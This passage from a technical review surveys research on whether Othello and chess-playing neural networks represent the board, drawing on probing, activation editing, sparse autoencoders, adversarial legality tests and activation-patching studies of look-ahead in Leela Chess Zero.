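With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With black and white as the labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and non-linear probes 98.7%. Linear probes on an untrained network scored only 34% to 37%. Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game, a more demanding baseline, was right 61.8% of the time. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast in an eight-layer model they had trained themselves, with 99.5% accuracy for "mine" and "yours" and at most 75.8% for black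 and white.

A linear code also makes editing simple. Each linear probe has a weight vector for every state of its square, so to turn a "yours" into a "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector to the activations:

x′ = x + αp

The edit changes the probe's score for "mine" from p · x to p · x + α(p · p), which is higher whenever α is positive. A single addition per layer left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" vector to remove a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

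Nanda and colleagues could then trace part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares have already been played, and a linear probe applied right after them distinguishes occupied squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's.

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe for flipped discs reached an F1 score of 97%, which combines the share of the probe's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" vector for one of these discs, the predictions mostly changed to fit a board on which it had not flipped, with 0.49 errors on average instead of 1.69. Because these discs are the difference between one position and the next, this is some evidence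 for a fuller world model that includes how moves change the board. The network must still combine information from many moves in parallel rather than update a board one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

### Chess learned from human games

Real training data rarely covers the possibilities as evenly as random games do. Karvonen reported that the methods of Nanda and colleagues had worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games. He suspected that this model had too few training games, and trained his chess models on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many.

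One model, with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, made legal moves 99.6% of the time and scored 46% against Stockfish 16 at its lowest level, rated roughly 1300. The other, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64%. Draws counted as half a win. By the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games matched a game in the training data, so the models were not just replaying games they had seen.

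Karvonen's linear probes sorted each square into one of 13 classes, either empty or one of the six piece types for each side. He trained one set of 64 probes on White's turns and another on Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the alternation between colours that defeated the early Othello probes doesn't arise. He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. They classified 99.1% of squares correctly on the smaller model and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with about 75% on untrained copies of the models.

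The 75% accuracy is a poor measure of how well the probes recovered pieces, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. F1 scores for each type of piece are more informative. On the untrained copies, the scores for bishops and knights were between 0.47 and 0.50, except for one knight score of 0.52, while the score for empty squares was 0.82. On the trained models, every score was above 0.97. The probes therefore recovered both pieces and empty squares, and overall accuracy understates the gain over an untrained network.

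The smaller model's board was most accurate at layer 6 of 8. The larger model reached comparable accuracy only at layer 12 of 16, and its board ended up slightly more accurate. It spread the work of computing the position over twice as many layers, although Karvonen had expected a network to do this as early as possible and leave the remaining layers for choosing a move.

For the editing test, he found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and deleted it by subtracting the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, without changing the transcript. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn. He repeated this for 5,000 positions.

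| | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without an edit, most illegal moves were moves of the deleted piece. An edit could therefore raise the score just by stopping the model from moving that piece. But the column for the original board shows that 14.6% of the larger model's moves after the edit were illegal there, compared with 8.0% on the board without the piece. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen's move to the square the piece had occupied, so the edit also changed how the model moved other pieces.

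These edits were less precise than those in Othello. After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the probes also became less certain about the other pawns. When he edited only one layer of the smaller model, 85.5% of moves were legal on the new board for the best layer, 7.7% for the first, and 42.5% for the last, which is hardly better than no edit. He got about 98% by trying a range of edit strengths for each position until one worked, so that figure is an upper limit.

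### Player skill

The human games in Karvonen's data came with the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. Weak players make different moves from strong ones, so a model can predict people's moves better if it estimates their skill. The moves of a game reveal more about that skill than the position alone does.

He trained a linear probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 88.6% on the smaller one, compared with about 70% on untrained copies. An earlier probe that predicted the exact rating was off by 150 points on average, against 215 for an untrained network. That contrast is less impressive, but most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a probe could do fairly well by predicting a rating near the middle.

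Unlike the board, skill was easiest to read at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board and some candidate moves alongside its estimate of skill, and combines them at the end. This fits the results, though he did not trace the computation.

He also tested whether the model's representation of player skill affects its moves. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it played. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger model's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector instead cut the score to 11.9%.

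The gain was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where the score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. The model may treat the strange opening as a sign of weak play and predict more weak play, and the vector may counteract this. The model can evidently play better than it normally does after a random opening. But strong and weak players may also differ in ways other than skill, such as the openings they prefer, so the vector may not represent skill alone.

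### Features found without board labels

All of these probes depend on a researcher's guess about what to look for, and the trouble with black and white shows how misleading a reasonable guess can be. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tried a method that doesn't use board labels in training. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small selection of vectors in a large dictionary:

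x ≈ Σ f_i(x) d_i + b

Each d_i is a fixed direction called a feature, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive on any given input. The autoencoder receives only the network's activations, so any feature that matches a piece on a square reflects how the network organises its information.

The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activations after the sixth layer of the eight-layer chess and Othello models, then compared the autoencoders' features with the actual boards. To calculate the coverage score, they found the feature that best matched each combination of piece and square, and averaged the F1 scores. The reconstruction score measures how well the active features together recover the board. For this score, they kept only features that, when active in 1,000 sample games,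 coincided with a certain piece on a certain square at least 95% of the time. They tested these features on 1,000 other games.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

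For the trained models, reconstruction is much better than coverage. Many features seem to represent common arrangements of several pieces. Such a feature reliably indicates that each piece in the arrangement is on its square, but it misses the same piece on the same square in other arrangements. Combining many of these features recovers most of the board, even though few individual features match one piece on one square.

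Karvonen and colleagues also found features for pins and for threats against a queen, along with many that responded only to particular characters in the transcript. As in Othello models, the features usually represented the board from the point of view of the player to move. These results make it less likely that the probes impose the board on the activations. But the researchers still needed the true boards to decide what each feature meant, and the linear probes recovered more of the board than any autoencoder did.

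### Seven other language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) asked whether the Othello results extend beyond one small network. They trained seven language models on Othello transcripts: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For each model, they compared a version pretrained on ordinary text with one that was not.

After training on all the random games, every version predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With 2,000 games, the error rate ranged from 34% to 77%. Earlier training on text often made the results worse, particularly when there was little Othello data. When the models trained on all the games had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, so near-perfect prediction of one move doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on later moves.

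Instead of repeating the board probes, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another. They looked for a linear map W that turns one model's activations F₁ into another's F₂ as closely as possible:

W* = argmin ‖W F₁ − F₂‖

Yuan and Søgaard learned one set of maps from matching positions and another without being told which positions matched. The mapped activations had cosine similarities between 69% and 97%, where 100% means that two vectors point in the same direction. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

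That seems too generous. The models compared had each learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time, so it is hard to interpret their similarity as agreement on an accurate board. Networks trained on the same transcripts could also have similar activations because they represent the same recent moves or the same stage of the game. The study is more useful for showing that very different language models can learn to predict legal Othello moves. They probably all do this by representing the board, as Othello-GPT does, but that is less well tested.

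### What an edit can establish

Hazineh and colleagues' smaller models show why decoding a board from a model isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. Their one-layer models predicted legal moves at least about 95% of the time, and linear probes recovered the board from them about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer model (90.8%). But when the researchers edited the decoded board, the predictions did not change to match, so the models apparently didn't use it to choose moves.

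Hazineh and colleagues replaced the eight-layer model's representation of one position with its representation of another, then compared the resulting predictions with those for the second position. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although probe accuracy there was 99.5%. The network had probably used the board information by then, and it remained in the residual stream.

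A successful edit therefore adds something that a probe can't provide. Suppose the predictions are

y = g(b̂, r)

where b̂ is the board that the network represents and r is everything else it has extracted from the moves. An edit changes b̂, leaves r roughly as it was, and checks whether y changes in the way the rules of the game require. If it does, g depends on b̂ in that position. The result doesn't show that g ignores r, or that the network would have predicted different moves if it had relied on r alone.

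For example, suppose four squares are empty near the end of an Othello game and all four are legal moves. A network could predict them correctly with the shortcut "choose any empty square", without representing any disc's colour. Now suppose an edit flips one disc in the network's represented board, which makes one of the four moves illegal, and the network stops predicting that move. This shows that the represented board can affect the prediction. But the shortcut would have been enough for the original position, and we can't tell from the edit how much the network was relying on the shortcut there.

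Nanda and colleagues found signs of such a mixture in Othello-GPT. For each position, they identified the first layer at which their probes decoded all 64 squares correctly and the first layer whose activations yielded the right set of legal moves. If every prediction were computed from the complete board, the board should come first. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and did so more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required the probes to decode only 90% of the board correctly, or only the squares needed to make each move legal.

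Yet edits after move 30 still worked, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, and that simpler ones may be enough late in the game. Or it may make a rough prediction in the early layers and use the board to refine it in later ones.

The choice of edits further limits the conclusion. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time, and Karvonen always deleted a piece that the model was about to move, where an effect should be easiest to see. All the researchers reported results for the layers and edit strengths that worked best. This is reasonable for testing whether the board information can control the predictions, but it doesn't show what share of ordinary predictions depends on it. Measuring that share would require removing the board information throughout ordinary games, leaving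 everything else intact, and counting how many legal predictions the network loses. Removing it cleanly would be difficult if the predictions come partly from many local rules, a possibility that behavioural tests examine more directly.

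## Behavioural tests of the board that transcript models infer

If a transcript model relies on local rules that usually work, some legal sequence of moves should lead it into a mistake. Researchers can look for such sequences without examining the model's activations, using only its predictions and an ordinary program that computes the correct position.

### Soundness and path independence

As before, let m be the moves played so far and F(m) the position they lead to. Let W(m) be the set of legal next moves and a(m) the move that the model predicts. The model is sound if

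a(m) ∈ W(m) for every legal transcript m of an unfinished game

A sound model never predicts an illegal move, so a single illegal prediction shows that a model is unsound, but even a million legal predictions can't prove that it is sound. Toshniwal et al. and Karvonen reported average legal-move rates, which don't show how often a model fails in unusual positions.

Path independence concerns pairs of transcripts. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, the model should permit the same continuations after both:

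if F(m₁) = F(m₂), then C(m₁) = C(m₂)

where C(m) is the set of continuations that the model permits after m. For example, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 and 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Nf3 lead to the same position. Black can legally reply 3...Bc5 in either case, so a model that permits this move after only one of the two orders is responding to something besides the position.

The position here includes the rights to castle and to capture en passant (a special capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares). After 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2 Ke7 3.Ke1 Ke8, the pieces stand as they did after 1.e4 e5, but the position is different because both kings have moved and neither player may castle any more. Path independence also doesn't require equal probabilities. A model of human play can reasonably give 3...Bc5 different probabilities after the two move orders, since the order may reveal something about the players.

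### Testing pairs of transcripts

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned path independence into a test. The paper first showed why checking only the next move can mislead. In its simplified Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. Yet if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

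Chess has similar cases. The position after 1.e4 e5 has the same legal next moves as the one reached when both kings then move out and back, since White's bishop and knight still block castling. The legal moves can first differ on the fifth ply from these positions, when White could castle in one game but not in the other. A model that does not track castling rights could therefore still pass a test of only the next move in these positions.

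The compression test of Vafa and colleagues checks whether a model permits the same continuations after two transcripts that lead to the same position. Their distinction test uses transcripts that lead to different positions. If a continuation is legal in only one of those positions, the model should permit it there and not in the other. The model permits a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments.

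Their most detailed results come from transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A model trained on random routes predicted legal turns almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection with 99% accuracy. The model was nearly perfect on the distinction test but scored 0.50 out of 1 for compression. For a model trained on shortest routes, the probe was 91% accurate and the compression score was 0.10. This model produced valid routes 99% of the time, but the rate fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones.

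Vafa and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello models. The model trained on random games did well on both tests, but the one trained on tournament games failed to match most pairs of openings that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced some of each model's moves with other legal ones, the random-game model still produced nearly perfect games, while the tournament model failed immediately.

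The threshold may account for some of the tournament model's poor compression score. A model that predicts good moves gives bad ones a low probability, so a legal but terrible move could fall just above 1% after one transcript and just below it after another, even if the model inferred the same correct board both times. The threshold can't explain the failure after detours, though, because those games contained illegal moves. The tournament model had apparently learned to track the board only in the kind of games that good players play.

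*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether Othello models apply what they have learned to new tasks. The models made legal moves nearly 100% of the time, but the board did not guide how they generalised. A model can therefore use the board for its training task without basing everything else it learns on it.

### Playing against the model

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched more aggressively for failures in chess. They trained 24 GPT-2-style models, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on games in UCI notation. The training data included three sets of random legal games, two sets of human games, and one set in which the engine Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength.

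For each set, they trained one model to predict the next token and another to give equal probability to every legal continuation. They also trained a version of each with a linear board probe attached, so the network learned to predict both the moves and the board.

Each model was tested on 1,000 openings, each made up of the first 10 plies of a training game. An adversary then played White, and the model played Black by choosing its most probable move. The adversary could play only legal moves, so any illegal move came from the model.

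The strongest of the five main adversaries tries every legal move w in the current position and looks up the probability that the model then gives to its most likely illegal reply r. It plays the move for which this probability is highest:

w* = argmax over legal w of [max over illegal r of p(r | m, w)]

The other adversaries choose a random legal move, the move to which the model assigns the highest probability, the legal move to which it assigns the lowest, or the move after which a board probe makes the largest error.

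None of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them at least one adversary succeeded in nearly 100% of games. The table covers the six models that were trained only to predict the next token. Its last column gives results for a variant of the strongest adversary that sums the probabilities of illegal replies instead of using only the highest.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random moves | Failures against the adversary |
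|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 human, high quality | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million engine | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human, Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

These failure rates include games in which the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the original version of the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. The model's ordinary error rate would produce far fewer illegal moves. In ordinary games, 0.14% of its moves are illegal, and it made an average of about 26 moves per game against this adversary, so only about 4% of games would contain an illegal move if the errors were spread evenly.

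False endings are weaker evidence against the models trained on human games. About 70% of the Lichess games ended early, mostly because someone resigned, so predicting an ending before checkmate can be a good guess about human behaviour. When the adversary played the legal moves that the Lichess model rated most likely, 21.2% of games ended in a false ending and 3.0% in an illegal move.

The Lichess model looks much sounder than the models trained on random games, but Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was only because it steered games back towards familiar positions. They therefore replaced the human openings with random legal ones. The original adversary's success rate rose from a little under 40% to 66.7% after 20 random plies, 78.5% after 40, and 86.4% after 60. This fits the result for the Othello model trained on tournament games. Training on human games seems to teach a network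 to track the board in positions people usually reach, but less accurately as the game moves away from them.

Some failures may have little to do with the board. The training sets contained no game longer than 150 plies, and many models, especially those trained to give equal probability to every legal continuation, suddenly became unreliable beyond that length. The equal-probability models often lasted longer against the adversaries than the ordinary ones, but most still failed eventually. A network that worked only from the current position would have no reason to fail at ply 151, but the GPT-2 design learns a separate embedding for each place in the sequence, so a failure there could come from an untrained embedding even if the network represents the board well.

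### Whether the decoded board determines the move

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board that a probe decodes affects the predicted move. If it does, confusing the probe should often cause illegal moves. But against the model trained on 10 million random games, the adversary designed to confuse the probe caused an illegal move in only 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for random moves. The probe did make more errors than usual, so the lower rate can't be explained by a failure to confuse it.

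When this adversary forced an illegal move, the researchers checked whether the move would have been legal on the decoded board. For the Lichess model, only 19.3% of the illegal moves would have been legal there. In the other cases, the decoded board was accurate enough to rule the move out, but the model predicted it anyway.

Training the probe together with the network made the decoded board almost perfect but barely reduced the illegal predictions. For the model trained on 10 million random games, probe accuracy in ordinary games rose from 95.5% to 100.0%, while the variant adversary's success rate went from 99.4% to 99.5%. For the Lichess model, the adversary's success rate fell from 48.1% to 41.7%. Changes to the last-layer activations that would improve the decoded board were nearly perpendicular to those that would improve the predicted move. The two outputs therefore seem to depend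 on different parts of the activations.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has a limited causal connection with the predictions. This is convincing for the last layer, where their probes read the board. Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect in that layer, but they worked in the middle ones. The two studies are compatible because a board in the middle layers can help produce the moves even if the copy in the last layer has little effect on them.

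The kinds of illegal moves also suggest that getting the board wrong isn't the only source of error. Some of the most common were attempts to move a piece that couldn't legally move, for instance because the king was in check, and mistakes such as jumping over a piece or castling illegally. A model could make any of these errors even if it had located every piece correctly. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving one of the opponent's pieces, would be clearer evidence that the model had the board wrong.

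### Training a network to output the board

Another possibility is that these networks can't track a chess position reliably, however they are trained. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) tested this by training networks to output the complete position instead of the next move. After every ply of 10 million Lichess games, the network predicts 75 labels, 64 for the contents of the squares and 11 for the side to move, castling rights, en passant rights and two move counters. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right.

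The study compared a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet). A recurrent network keeps a summary of the game so far and updates it after each move, much as a person would update a real board. A transformer instead goes back over the earlier moves and has only a fixed number of layers to combine them.

Walker and Lyons tested each network on 10,000 unseen human games and 10,000 random legal games. The human games averaged 69 plies and the random ones 328, so they also cut the random games to match the human games' lengths. The table shows the share of exact positions for networks with about 8 million parameters and for the largest, which have 35 to 43 million.

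| | Human, 8 million | Human, largest | Shortened random, 8 million | Shortened random, largest | Full random, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4% | 99.96% | 39.1% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 96.6% | 99.95% | 74.7% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1% | 99.99% | 81.6% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1% | 99.96% | 88.4% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

The smaller transformer did much worse than the recurrent networks, but a larger one largely closed the gap on human games. The largest networks were at least 99.93% exact even on positions that never occurred in training, so they weren't just recalling positions. Random games were harder than human games, even when shortened to the same length. The largest transformer tracked 99.6% of human games without error, compared with 76.6% of the shortened random games and 4.9% of the full-length ones.

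Part of the drop on the full random games comes from the move counters, which reach values that are rare in human games. Gated DeltaNet got both counters right in 65.9% of positions, but all 64 squares right in 87.4%. The largest transformer got all the squares right in 81.3% of positions.

State tracking is supervised in this benchmark, because training penalises every wrong square after every ply, whereas it is emergent in the models of Karvonen and of Li and colleagues, whose training target doesn't include the board. The near-perfect scores show that a transformer of modest size can compute the board from a human game, but not that a network trained on moves will do so or will use the board to choose a move.

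The results on random games show that even a network trained on millions of human games, with the correct board as its target at every ply, doesn't fully learn rules that hold in all legal positions. It would be surprising if a transcript model trained only to predict moves in such games did better.

### Many local rules

The tests so far do not show how a network computes the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* is a 2024 interim report by four researchers, including Karvonen. Its main claim is that Othello-GPT works out the board from many independent rules, each covering a small part of it.

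One such rule applies when a player places a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 already have discs. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a new disc at the end of a row tends to flip its neighbours. But the rule sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the mistake. Across many games, the researchers saw the network's estimates for individual squares go up and down from layer to layer, as expected if it were adding up rules that are only usually right.

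They found similar rules for predicting moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make an Othello move legal. Some neurons in the network's feed-forward layers respond to a small group of patterns that all make the same move legal. In three of the later layers, these neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, which suggests that many neurons contribute to the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that the network may also use a single compact algorithm alongside these rules.

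Commenters on the post replied that any fast parallel computation looks like this inside. A circuit that computes exact sums consists of simple local operations, and a program that checks for legal moves runs a long series of local checks. Others pointed out that the network has too few layers to update the board move by move, and that it can't feed the finished board from one move back into its early layers at the next. Rules that are usually right, with later corrections, may be close to the best method available to a network with this architecture.

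The replies make one persuasive point, which is that finding local rules doesn't show that there is no board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, replaced the network's activations with ones computed from a completely different board, and the predictions largely fitted the new board. The later layers can therefore work from a whole board, even if the earlier ones assemble it piecemeal. The model trained on random games also passed the compression and distinction tests, so a collection of local rules can be consistent enough to behave like a world model almost all the time.

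Othello-GPT is still not sound, since Li and colleagues found that it made an illegal prediction in 0.01% of cases. Its good record with detours is also weaker evidence than it seems. In chess, an adversary that always played the model's least likely legal move caused illegal replies about as often as random moves did, and far less often than an adversary that searched for moves the model would answer illegally. A similarly direct search might find many more failures in Othello-GPT.

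### Why legal play reveals nothing about Leela

None of these tests would be informative for Leela, because a filter removes illegal moves from its output. Even if the network gave an illegal move the highest score, an adversary could never make Leela play it, however poorly the network represented the rules. The same filter on a transcript model would hide every illegal move that Balogh and Jelasity found.

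The scores before the filter wouldn't help much either. If training uses the same filter, it doesn't lower the scores of illegal moves, so a high score for one would not be evidence that the network represents the board incorrectly.

Testing Leela for path independence is just as uninformative. The copy that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, so the two openings that end with a bishop on c4 and a knight on f3 give it identical inputs, and its outputs must be identical too. The standard version also receives earlier positions, so it could use that history to respond differently to the two openings without being mistaken about the board. The only informative aspect of Leela's behaviour is the quality of its moves, and there is a parallel dispute there over whether it looks ahead or has memorised patterns of several moves.

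### What an accurate probe and an illegal move mean together

A transcript model can have a high probe score and still lose to an adversary because the probe's accuracy is an average over squares and typical positions, while the adversary looks for reachable positions where the model does worst. Even with 97% accuracy, the probe on the Lichess model gets about two of the 64 squares wrong in a typical position.

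Wrong squares can't fully explain the illegal moves, though, because the decoded board usually ruled out the ones that the probe-based adversary forced. The network must sometimes have accurate information about the board and still predict a move that the board forbids. In those positions, it may be using a shortcut instead of the board, or it may be using the board but misapplying a difficult rule, such as getting out of check. The experiments don't separate these two possibilities. That would require editing the board in the middle layers during games that an adversary wins and checking whether the illegal prediction changes.

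Together, these results are evidence of a partial world model. The probes and edits still support a world model in the narrow sense of a representation of the current position that affects the output, at least for positions like those in training. The chess models don't meet the fuller definition, which also includes the rules for how moves change the position. They have learned these rules well enough for almost every position in an ordinary game, but not for every position that legal moves can reach.

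## Causal experiments on look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues combined activation patching, ablation and a probe to test whether Leela represents future moves. They used chess puzzles in which the best move works only because of a move two plies later.

### A network without a history

The Leela network in these experiments has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. It plays strongly even without external search. A bot that used only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games on Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

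The standard version of the network reads the seven previous positions as well as the current one. This complicated activation patching, which compares two inputs that differ in one detail, because a pawn added to the current position would be missing from the earlier ones unless a researcher also constructed a plausible history for it. Jenner and colleagues tried filling the history with zeros, repeating the current position, and inventing a legal but meaningless history. These substitutes barely affected the output in most positions, but in some they changed it a lot, and the researchers couldn't tell why.

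They therefore fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) until it behaved the same with and without the history, and left the history out of all their experiments. The tuned copy matched the original on the puzzles and in games between the two. Some attention heads they had interpreted before fine-tuning seemed to do the same job afterwards, though they checked this only informally. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reused the tuned copy because it makes altered positions easier to generate.

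Removing the history also makes the results easier to interpret. The opponent's last move is a clue to what the opponent threatens, and a network that receives it as input might be responding to a familiar sequence of moves. The tuned copy receives only the current board, so if two boards differ on one square, every difference inside the network must come from that square.

### The puzzle and its squares

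The paper's running example is a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight to force checkmate. White moves the knight to g6, checking the king on h8. The king can't escape to g8 because White's queen covers that square, so Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate.

| Square | Role in the puzzle |
|---|---|
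| g6 | Target of the first ply (the knight lands here) and of the second (the pawn captures here) |
| d4 | Source of the third ply (the rook starts here) |
| h4 | Target of the third ply (the rook lands here) |
| h6 | The square that differs in the altered version of the position |

The first ply, the knight's move to g6, loses the knight. It is a good move only because of the third ply, the rook's move to h4, so a network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move while it is still choosing the knight's move.

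Such a representation could be anywhere in the network. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store information about a future move on the squares involved in that move, because the policy head scores each move using only that move's squares. If the network handles future moves in a similar way, information about the rook's move should be in the vector for d4 or h4.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

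The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which extracts them automatically from human games. In every puzzle only one move keeps the player's advantage, and the data include the principal variation. They used only puzzles with a principal variation of at least three plies.

Most of these puzzles were too easy to be useful, because a network could solve them by recognising a common pattern on the board. Jenner and colleagues filtered them using Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters, and discarded any puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. The remaining puzzles require whatever Leela does better than the small network.

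They also required Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves, so it solves every puzzle in the set. When Leela solves a puzzle, the correct line is the obvious one to look for in its activations. When it fails, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and a researcher wouldn't know which.

The last condition was that Little Demon 2 had to assign at least 50% probability to the opponent's reply in the principal variation, so that the reply was fairly obvious. If Black had two reasonable replies to the first ply, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single third ply to find.

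About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. Sandmann and colleagues got 23,601 when they applied the same criteria to the same network. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by judging whether a few puzzles seemed interesting, and they report that they didn't tune the thresholds on any interpretability results. But they decided to filter with a weaker network because of early results. In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that the first experiments on tactical puzzles were noisy and often showed small effects, and that discarding the puzzles the weaker network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner". The effect sizes therefore apply to positions that the researchers selected to make look-ahead visible.

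### Corrupted positions

Each puzzle also needed a corrupted version in which the solution fails for a reason that is easy to miss. For a typical position, a program generated a few hundred candidates, each made by adding one pawn on an empty square, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square.

The program kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% and Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also rejected changes that made the player's position clearly better by Leela's evaluation. Such a change might put the opponent's queen where the player can take it, which makes the original move worse only because a better one is now available. From the remaining candidates, the program picked the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

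In the example, the corruption changes h6. That square must be empty in the original position for the rook on h4 to attack the king on h8, so the corruption must put something there. This would block the rook's check, and the knight sacrifice would fail. Leela's output reflects this, while Little Demon 2's hardly changes.

### Patching one square at a time

Jenner and colleagues patched one square's vector in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

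In the early layers of the example, h6 matters most because it is the only square where the inputs differ and the difference hasn't yet spread far. In the late layers, the most important square is g6, which the policy head reads to score the knight's move. In the middle layers, it is h4.

The same pattern holds on average across all the puzzles. Patching the target square of the third ply at layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04. That would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%, or 90% to 58%.

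For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the corrupted one and the targets of the first and third plies. These maxima averaged 0.55 ± 0.01, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because one square, chosen in advance based on the hypothesis, is measured against whichever of 61 others has the largest effect. The chosen square's effect is still more than three times as large.

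The size of 1.88 is harder to interpret than the comparison. Leela gives the correct move at least 50% in the original position and less than 10% in the corrupted one, so the full corruption always lowers the log odds by more than 2.2, and in many puzzles it must lower them by far more. The average effect of one square is large on this scale, but it doesn't show what fraction of the relevant information is on that square.

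The location is the important part of the result. In the example, h4 is the same in both inputs, but by layer 10 its vector differs between the two runs, and this difference decides whether Leela plays the knight to g6. The network must have brought information about h6 to h4, which White's rook won't reach for another two plies.

Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions using the value head, measuring the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move. The results were similar, which they expected because both heads take their input from the same 15 layers. The repeat is therefore a check on the measurement more than an independent replication.

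### One attention weight out of 1.5 million

If information about the third ply is on h4 in the middle layers, it has to reach g6 before the policy head can use it to score the first ply. Only attention moves information between squares, so the researchers looked for an attention head that moves it from h4 to g6. They patched the output of each of the network's 360 heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (the twelfth head in the twelfth layer) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

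In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights was the one with the target square of the first ply as the query and that of the third as the key. In the example, this weight controls how much information g6 receives from h4. This pattern suggests that the head moves information from a later move to an earlier one, which Jenner and colleagues describe as "backward in time". Time here means the order of moves in the puzzle, since the network computes everything in one pass before White moves.

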